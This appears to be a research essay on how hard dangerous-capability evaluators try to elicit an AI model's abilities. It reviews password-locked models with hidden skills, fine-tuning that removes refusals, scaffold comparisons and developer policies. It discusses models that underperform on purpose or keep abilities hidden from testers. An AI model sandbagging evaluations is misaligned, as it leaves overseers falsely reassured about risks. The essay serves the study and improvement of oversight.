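An adaptation rule works only if an early result predicts a later one. INHANCE's committee chose doses after two weeks for a trial that would judge them at week 12, and the drug's advantage over placebo was similar at both times. Testers deciding where to put their effort need a comparable signal, one they can use to estimate roughly how much a better scaffold or fine-tuning will add before they do the work. Researchers have measured many such gains since 2023. Few asked whether anyone could have predicted the gain, but several published enough figures for a reader to check.

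### Early estimates of the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as tools, prompts and scaffolds. A five-point gain on a maths benchmark is hard to compare with one on a trivia benchmark, so they expressed each improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If an enhanced model trained with compute C does as well as an unenhanced one trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

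Toolformer, for example, was a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. Most techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

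These figures probably overstate how much the techniques help. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers, often the ones that introduced the techniques, and researchers seldom publish techniques that fail. The gains were also uneven. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved its scores on tests of instruction following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but it didn't improve scores on many other language benchmarks.

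Many enhancements start to work only once a model is large enough, and this is the hardest finding to accommodate in a rule set in advance. If a developer tried step-by-step prompting on a small model and saw no benefit, leaving it out of the tests of the next, larger model could easily have been a mistake.

### Recovering an ability known to be there

In an ordinary test, testers don't know how well the model could do, so they can't tell how much of its ability they missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password.

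The strong models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The main tasks were writing code (3,837 problems), solving mathematics problems (12,500), explaining faults in code (3,726) and answering multiple-choice questions (15,439).

Fine-tuning on good worked answers recovered most of the locked models' hidden ability. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Before fine-tuning, the locked models scored about as badly as the weak model they imitated, so those scores did not predict the large gains in every task or the number of examples needed.

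Two other results are more troubling for anyone who wants a stopping rule. In one, fine-tuning on worked answers from a mediocre model raised the score partway, after which adding more answers didn't help. The training data caused this plateau, but a tester might reasonably have taken it for the model's limit.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and needs no worked examples. This recovered most of the ability in the two code tasks, provided the model started from a good enough level. In mathematics, models that imitated a very weak one failed to find good solutions, so training had little to reinforce. The poor baseline predicted a small gain from reinforcement learning, but it did not show that the models lacked the ability. A rule that stopped after reinforcement learning failed would have missed ability the models already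 had.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a hidden ability in a real model may be harder to bring out than one they had planted. In a smaller experiment, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on easily unlocked models reflects the weakness of those models and is weak evidence of how a method would do on harder cases.

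### Two scores of zero in OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because anyone could fine-tune it after the release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget.

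One biology test consists of long-form questions on which experts score roughly 20%. The model prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts. The researchers also ran the model in five simulated computer networks, where it had to chain together the steps of an attack. It scored zero, and after fine-tuning it still scored zero unless it was given hints.

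A rule that used only the score would treat these two zeros alike, even though the failures had different causes. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser. In the cyber tests, the original model had never refused, and browsing helped the fine-tuned model make progress only 4% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

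The refusal rate is a better candidate for a signal than the score because testers can measure it before they fine-tune anything. If a model fails because it refuses, the test has barely measured its ability, and the case for another step is strong. A low refusal rate doesn't rule out another step, because a model that tries and fails may still have room to improve. The run may have been too short, for example. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Wallace and colleagues' explanation also needs testing as a prediction, because they offered it after seeing the results, and for a single model.

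On professional-level hacking puzzles, early gains did track later ones. Fine-tuning on 264 easier puzzles raised the score by an amount within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues then tried other approaches, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next actions. None added more than four percentage points. This is decent evidence of a plateau, although they concede that their scaffolds were simple and that other groups had improved results with more elaborate ones.

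None of these scores alone could settle whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, because OpenAI defines its "High" threshold in biology by whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, not by a test score. The company therefore used o3, an earlier model it had already placed below "High", for comparison. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the others. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, it fell short of the expert score of 54%. No version beat o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

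### One scaffold, opposite results

Claude Code is a scaffold that Anthropic built for its own models to write software in. Two groups tested whether Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, scored higher with Claude Code than with a scaffold built by outsiders. One found that Claude Code nearly doubled the score, and the other found no difference.

The doubling came on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. A Princeton team had run many models on it in a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini then ran the benchmark with Claude Code as the scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives scores for four models in both scaffolds.

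| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 started about two points apart, but one gained twice as much as the other from the new scaffold, Claude Code. Testers who could try it on only one model might well have picked Opus 4.1, which had the highest starting score. They would have seen that score fall and concluded that Claude Code was no improvement.

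Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a single run for each result, and the percentages correspond to 45 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 7 points. Opus 4.1's drop of four tasks could easily be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is too large to be luck. Correcting grading errors raised Opus 4.5's score further, to 95%. Many of these errors had come to light only because a strong model gave valid answers in unexpected forms.

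The run with Claude Code was also cheaper, at $87, compared with $153 and $169 for the two runs in which Opus 4.5 scored 42%. A better scaffold can waste fewer tokens, so an elicitation step can cost less than the one before it, even though steps are defined as levels of added effort. When a scaffold costs less, there is little point in waiting for a promising signal before trying it.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports the opposite result for the same model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. To account for chance, METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of them, which is nearly a tie. For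 GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat Triframe in only 14.5% of resamples.

METR had also found no major improvement in its earlier trials of these company scaffolds, on Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To check whether Opus 4.5 had run short of tokens in Claude Code, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The results probably differ largely because Claude Code replaced a different scaffold in each test. CORE-Agent contained detailed instructions that had worked for weaker models, and the Princeton team suspects that they may have held Opus 4.5 back. METR's ReAct contains much less that could hinder a strong model. The gain from a new scaffold therefore depends partly on the faults of the old one, and a tester can't assume the same gain from a different starting point. Differences between the tasks may matter too. AISI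 describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", which fits both results.

### Three scaffolds in turn

Comparing two scaffolds shows whether a model's baseline score predicts its gain. Testers following a multi-step plan also need to know whether the gain from one step predicts the gain from the next. Starace (2026) ran three scaffolds on each of five models in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and published enough detail to check both.

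GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace tested three scaffolds on 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold, ReAct, was the baseline. In the second, the model alternated between planning, acting and rating its own work. In the third, it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. The table gives the scores on the harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault spoiled.

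| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace predicted, in a plan registered before the runs, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, but the opposite happened on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest, gained the most at 28 points. This result should worry developers who assume that a more capable model needs less elicitation.

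The gain from the second scaffold did not predict the effect of the third. Haiku gained 19 points with the second, then lost more than that with the third. Gemini gained only 6, a difference that could be chance, and then another 11. A rule to stop testing as soon as a new scaffold added less than 10 points would have stopped Gemini at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 78%. Both later passed 80%, so if that were the capability threshold, the rule would have falsely reassured testers.

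The baseline score predicted the gain from changing scaffolds somewhat better, but only for models that were already doing well. Counting the easier and harder questions separately gives ten baselines. For the four above 75%, the best alternative scaffold added at most 6 points, partly because there was little left to gain. For the four below 60%, the best gain ranged from 2 to 28 points. Haiku gained 19 points from a baseline of 31% on the harder questions, but only 2 points from 46% on the easier ones.

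This is the opposite of what a dangerous-capability test needs. Testers need to predict the gain for low-scoring models, but the baseline was almost uninformative for those models. They have little need to predict the gain for a model that is already over the threshold.

The ReAct baseline had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so part of each gain over it may come from the tools. Those two scaffolds shared the same tools, so this does not affect Gemini's jump from 75% to 86% between them. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, and the gains might be smaller with it on. Still, Starace's advice to run at least one alternative scaffold before trusting a score seems right and is inexpensive to follow. Gemini's 86% came from the scaffold with the lowest cost per correct answer on the study's harder set.

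### Borrowing the prediction from earlier models

If a model's own baseline is a poor guide to how much it will gain from a step, testers might look at how much other models gained from the same step. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the leaderboard that hosts CORE-Bench and several other benchmarks. On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one raised some models' scores and lowered others. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks, the specialised scaffold raised the score of every model that had results for both scaffolds.

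A tester could therefore have predicted the direction of the change for a new model with some confidence on tasks like those in ScienceAgentBench, but not on GAIA. Gundlach and colleagues could not fully explain why some models benefit more than others. They also caution that a scaffold designed for one benchmark may fit it too closely for the gain to carry over to other tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether models keep their ranking when the scaffold changes. Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings changed substantially on most of the benchmarks. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), who found across 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks that the ranking stayed stable while predictions of the actual scores got worse. A stable ranking would help someone choose which model to buy, but it would be less useful for judging whether a particular model is over a threshold, since every model's score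 could rise by 20 points without changing the ranking.

Predictions based on earlier models can also go out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best scaffolded systems with strong models in a basic scaffold on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, scaffold designers have fallen behind, or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference.

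Scaffolding still made a difference in more recent tests. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the same benchmark, changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch upgraded its set-up in February 2026 and that scores on the 484 tasks it uses then rose significantly. The upgrade was a sensible way to raise scores, but it changed the scaffold, the software environment and the token limits all at once, so the results can't be used to predict how any one of those changes would affect the next model.

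### Gains that come from a bad first run

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is unusual in testing directly whether a model's baseline score predicts how scaffolding changes it. It used safety benchmarks, which measure a model's behaviour rather than its capability. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, one scaffold tended to change the score less favourably where the baseline was higher. The rank correlation was −0.41, with a p-value of 0.0495, just below the usual cutoff. This correlation accounts for about a sixth of the variation in ranks, so a rule based on it would often be wrong.

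Part of a correlation like this can arise by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% in each of two scaffolds, and testers run 45 tasks in each. If the first score happens to be 42%, the second will still be 50% on average, and the new scaffold will appear to add 8 points. If the first score happens to be 58%, the new scaffold will appear to do harm. Low baselines will therefore seem to predict large gains even though the new scaffold has no effect. Chance understates the low baselines here for the same reason that it exaggerates the winning dose's result in a dose selection. This effect also distorts the CORE-Bench and GAIA figures to some degree.

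Testers can remove the problem by measuring the baseline twice on separate random sets of tasks. They use one score to make the prediction and the other to calculate the gain, so bad luck in the first no longer counts as improvement. None of these scaffold comparisons used this design, which is another reason to treat their apparent patterns cautiously.

### How much weight a low score can bear

A developer that can't predict the gain could leave room for it. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", under which safeguards would begin at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. Choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. Suppose the dangerous level is an 80% success rate and the developer allows for 28 points, the largest gain in Starace's comparison. Every model that scores 52% or more would then need the safeguards. On the harder GAIA questions, that would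 include Sonnet, which started at 52% and did not exceed 74% with any scaffold in the study. A 20-point buffer would have excluded Sonnet, but it would also have excluded Opus, which started at 56% and reached 84%.

The errors could also be systematic, because a model, unlike a drug, may respond to being tested or trained. AISI found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but its report on models released up to October 2025 found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. A high score on fresh tasks still shows that the model can do them, so a rule based on observed scores is weakened only when scores are low or flat, since these might reflect the model's response to testing or training rather than its ability. More runs would not help, because the same response could lower every score. A plan can therefore let an encouraging result trigger extra elicitation, but it should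 not let a discouraging one cancel the minimum steps it lists.

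## How developers and evaluators now decide how much elicitation to do

In March 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks on their own, along with separate guidelines for elicitation. Under the guidelines, the type of failure a model shows determines whether testers have to do more work. This is close to an adaptation rule, closer than Anthropic's current policy is. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and METR (2024) described the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Nothing has replaced them, though. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not cover agents and refers evaluators to METR's protocol, among other documents.

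### METR's rule for sorting failures

METR's testers start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they give it a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to manage long tasks. They then run it on development tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures.

| Type of failure | Example | What testers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix every one, even during the final test |
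| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then let it count |
| Tradeoff: a fix for some tasks may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious or handle it like a real failure |

The testers stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and addressed every major type of failure. They may also stop after addressing the five most important causes if fixing those keeps exposing new ones. If a spurious failure turns up in the final test, they can fix it and run the task again, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success.

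This rule depends on why a model failed, so it can distinguish between failures with the same score. For example, OpenAI's two scores of zero for gpt-oss-120b had different causes. Refusals caused the zero in biology, and METR lists these as spurious. Giving up too easily contributed to the zero in cybersecurity, and METR lists this as a tradeoff. Testers following the guidelines would therefore have had to work on both problems and could not have taken either zero as the model's limit.

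Deciding whether a model's failure is spurious or real takes judgement, and METR gives some guidance. It counts a bad habit as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if the errors mostly go in one direction. For example, a model that always assumes a task should be easier than it is has a spurious failure, but one that misjudges how many tokens an approach will need, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, has a real one. METR had not tested whether these types of failure behave as expected.

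The limit of five causes is the weakest part. New failures often appear because the model is getting further into the task, which suggests that elicitation is still working. Letting testers stop then saves money but may end a search that is still productive.

METR lets testers decide which runs to exclude or repeat because of spurious failures, but rightly says they should not use this freedom to lower the total score. If the score falls significantly after they remove or redo runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. A third party can also audit the decision to stop elicitation by reading the transcripts from the final test and checking that the guidelines allow each remaining failure, such as a real failure that testers had tried and failed to fix.

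At the end, the researchers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests testing that declaration later by having another team try to improve it. It also suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model whose full ability the testers already know.

### When METR would stop running tasks

METR's wider protocol also has a statistical rule. Suppose a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, but the confidence interval still includes the threshold after one run of each task. The developer can either rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold or treat the model as above it. This rule suits a dangerous-capability test because inconclusive results count against the model.

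METR asks for a statistical correction for these repeated looks at the data. Without one, five looks would raise the risk of false reassurance from 2.5% to about 7% for a model exactly at the threshold.

A footnote weakens this caution by allowing testers to save computing costs by cutting the harder tasks short if the model is "obviously unlikely to succeed". This amounts to a futility stop based on the testers' impression, and it applies to the tasks where success would be most alarming. An unpromising start can be misleading, as it would have been on some of AISI's cyber tasks. A written criterion for "obviously" would help, as would running a random sample of these tasks to the full budget.

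METR sets the amount of elicitation by what a developer could reasonably spend, which is about a month and less than $2 million per evaluation. According to METR's *autonomy evals guide*, a small, experienced team should be able to do the work in that time, though finding and correcting failures during the final test may take a lot of labour. METR argues that if such a team cannot raise the model's capabilities much in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. However, it cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that later progress in the field may make a difficult improvement easy.

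The protocol leaves a safety margin for improvements of this kind. METR groups tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level after that covers tasks four times as long, up to level 6, which runs from 64 to 256 hours. Testers average the success rates within each level and add the averages together to get a total, L. They then convert it to a time horizon in hours:

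H = 4ᴸ / 60

METR thought a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. It called this a very conservative bound and had no fuller set of thresholds it felt able to defend.

Better elicitation can use up the margin more easily than it might seem. Suppose a model solves every task at level 0, 90% at level 1, 60% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and none at higher levels. Its L is 2.7 and its time horizon is 42 minutes. If better elicitation raised the success rates at levels 2 and 3 by 15 points each, L would be 3.0 and the horizon 64 minutes. Several scaffold changes in the GAIA and CORE-Bench experiments added more than 15 points.

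METR's later work shows how hard it is to meet the standard. Under its protocol, the test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. The 2024 guidelines list basic training as an agent as a minimum, yet METR stopped work on DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 while it still suspected that such training might help. Anyone could already download the model, so no safeguards depended on the result.

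### What government institutes ask for

The British institute's protocol focuses on the quality of elicitation experiments more than their quantity. Over two months, AISI standardised how its teams run these experiments and wrote a checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and conduct a pilot study. They report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues do not repeat failed attempts. Later testers can also see which steps did nothing for earlier models, and a plan needs this kind of evidence to predict gains.

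AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft". The checklist covers fixing egregious failures, using tools properly and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help, but AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that its researchers are still developing. ICH similarly allows general principles to replace a specific rule in exploratory trials. But testers cannot use "exhausting" the techniques as a stopping point, because they can always write another prompt.

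A more useful limit comes from AISI's interest in attackers with different levels of technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power. Testers could list the elicitation steps available to an amateur with a subscription, and separately those available to a well-funded team with its own engineers, which would give them a reason to stop that does not depend on the score. The lists would need regular updates, since a technique that requires specialists this year may be included in a free software package next year.

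The International Network's guide, which draws on AISI's protocol, suggests using two to five tasks for initial exploration and 70–80% for tuning, with 20–30% held out for the final measurement. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and the guide notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. For a threshold decision, the size of the final set matters just as much. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and 25 are held out, a model has to fail all 25 before testers can say with 97.5% confidence that its success rate is below 20%. Testers who want to rule out a capability need a larger held-out set than these percentages usually provide.

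According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (safety and security chapter, Appendix 3). This means the score should reflect what the test was meant to measure, it should apply under real conditions, and another team should be able to reproduce it. External validity matters most for elicitation, because a score from a weak scaffold is poor evidence of what a capable attacker could do. Reproducibility offers less protection, since a developer could perfectly reproduce a result from a mediocre scaffold.

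### Anthropic's move away from fixed rules

Anthropic began with firmer rules than it has now. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' capabilities to safeguards, and identified several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their elicitation. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or picking the best of several answers. METR had listed written reasoning as a minimum in March 2024. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

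The company responded by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, to avoid rushing elicitation. This was sensible, because a deadline is a poor reason to stop. But the change removed one of the few limits that outsiders could easily check, and the company did not replace it with a rule about how much elicitation to do.

Anthropic also found that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the required "6x scaling buffer", a margin for growth in the model's scale. It said its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer's size, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Google DeepMind had used similar numbers in its first Frontier Safety Framework, also in 2024. It aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, with tests designed to give a warning before a model reached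 a dangerous level. Rules like these set when to test, but not what to do if the first score is low.

As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a clear rule for acting on a result. Anthropic could deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the existing capability thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to strengthen its safeguards and conduct a follow-up assessment to confirm that it did not need even stronger ones.

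The 2026 rewrite dropped much of this structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed and often critical commentaries on AI companies' safety documents, identifies flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

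There is a good case for flexibility, because a list of benchmarks written a year ago might now measure very little. Anthropic admits that, as a result, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Drug regulators faced the same uncertainty and asked trial sponsors to write down in advance which changes they might make and how they would choose among them. Anthropic could do something similar without naming every benchmark. For example, it could commit to trying at least two scaffolds and a version of the model without refusals before relying on any low score.

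The policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of all its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both conditions for a separate analysis depend on Anthropic already knowing how capable the model is. If weak elicitation makes a new model look no more capable than the old one, neither condition will trigger an analysis.

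### What the 2026 system cards show

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

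For CB-1, Anthropic has in effect reversed the null hypothesis. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, so it treats its strongest models as if they do and applies the safeguards. Elicitation then matters much less, because a low score would not remove any protection. The tests still have fixed marks for "notable" performance. On two long virology tasks, the mark was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, the mark was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58.

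For CB-2 the presumption is reversed, and the decision rests on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold because it showed weak original thinking, poor strategic judgement and a tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities, which gives some protection if that conclusion is wrong.

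Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Comparing a model with its predecessor is efficient, but if each new model may be three points better than the last without raising concern, five models can add fifteen points. Trial statisticians call a similar problem biocreep, in which regulators approve a drug for being only slightly worse than the current one, then use it as the standard for the next. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses gives some protection against this, as long as the list stays the same.

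In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from an exercise in which teams used the model to write scientific plans. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. He is right to ask, because without that number outsiders cannot tell whether a score was close enough to the threshold to justify more elicitation.

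### Which version of the model to test

The cards are more specific about refusals. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it found that refusals lowered scores in the expert exercises and the automated CB-1 tests, so it took several results from an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful answers removed. This is the clearest case of adaptation in the cards, because a known cause of low scores led to a specific change.

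The helpful-only version was an imperfect substitute for the final model. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic suspects it may have been worse than the final model at judging its own plans, which were often too optimistic. Because it came from an earlier point in training, it may also have lacked some of the final model's ability. METR's guidelines recommend running several versions and using the one that performs best. A plan modeled on a clinical trial would name both versions in advance and compare the higher score with the threshold.

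Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A low score for Fable on a biology test might only show that its safeguards worked. To find out what the model can do, both internal and external testers need the version with fewer safeguards. Under the checklist in *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, developers should offer external evaluators at least a helpful-only version with no protections that operate while the model is running.

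There is less agreement on fine-tuning. METR treats a basic amount as compulsory, while that checklist lists further training on similar tasks as a "bonus". OpenAI gives the planned release of a model's weights as an example of when to fine-tune. This is a good trigger because testers know about the release before they see any scores, so they can't be accused of reacting to the result. However, METR wants fine-tuning partly because someone might steal the weights, and this trigger misses that risk when no release is planned.

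Elicitation results also depend on the people using the model. Two of the chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it the lowest possible score. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors that others carried forward. A panel of three could easily have missed the people who get the most out of the model, so a test plan should specify the number and skill of participants as well as the scaffold and token budget.

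For models that do not advance the capability frontier, Anthropic may leave out costly studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, because it thinks the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. That is plausible for a small, cheap model, but in general this approach relies on inexpensive tests to decide whether to run expensive ones. A model's early scores are a poor guide to how much it will gain from more elicitation effort, so this decision needs a written criterion more than most do.

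Changes to the tests can also disturb comparisons. Anthropic updated the virology questions so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one, which reversed their order. Anthropic reported both sets of results and considered the differences unimportant, which is fair when every score is far above the mark. The same differences could change the outcome of a threshold decision that depended on whether a model had improved on its predecessor.

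### Who sees the results, and who can order more work

In a drug trial, an independent committee sees the interim results and applies the adaptation rule, and the sponsor ideally learns only what to do next. AI developers usually combine these roles. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. So the people who decide whether there was enough elicitation know the scores and have an interest in the launch.

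Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but the timing limits what reviewers can do. They receive a report within a week of its submission to the board, after the executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. They judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they can recommend ways to reduce the risks. They can also criticise a decision to stop testing too soon, but the model may already be on sale because Anthropic does not tie these reports to individual releases.

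Such a review is compulsory only if Anthropic has heavily redacted the report and concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Otherwise, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, can request one. The requirement therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is the judgement that most needs checking. If under-elicitation made a model appear to fall below the threshold, no review would be required.

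Two newer arrangements bring outsiders in earlier. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

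These assessors may learn more about a developer's tests than a reviewer who reads a finished report, but they are still in a weaker position than a trial committee. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to act, whereas the assessors influence developers mainly through what they publish. The threat of a critical report might persuade a developer to try another scaffold, but the assessors can't require it.

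In November, a dispute arose over a threshold that had no rule for handling uncertainty in outside evidence. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

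METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers and compares the current pace with a specific baseline. But if the two are roughly comparable, METR's range, from just under 2 to 3, cannot rule out a doubling. Under METR's 2024 protocol, a developer in that position would have to gather more evidence or treat the model as over the threshold. Anthropic had already acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

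Giving outsiders the power to order more tests would help, but developers may resist it, and assessors may not want the responsibility. A written adaptation rule would make that power less necessary. If the rule required another elicitation step whenever a result was inconclusive, an assessor would only have to check whether the developer had taken that step, and could publish the answer. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. The same reviewer could check an elicitation rule if Anthropic's policy contained one.

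## Preregistration protocols written for AI evaluations

To check whether a developer kept to its elicitation rule, an outside reviewer must compare the tests with a dated copy of the rule. PREP-Eval, the preregistration protocol from Carro and colleagues, explains how to write and deposit such a document. It covers planning thoroughly, but evaluators can still change almost anything later if they explain the change.

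### The six phases of PREP-Eval

| Phase | What evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system under test, the criteria for success, the resources and the risks |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the methods, and specify the analysis |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and, at step 3.2, deposit it in a time-stamped repository |
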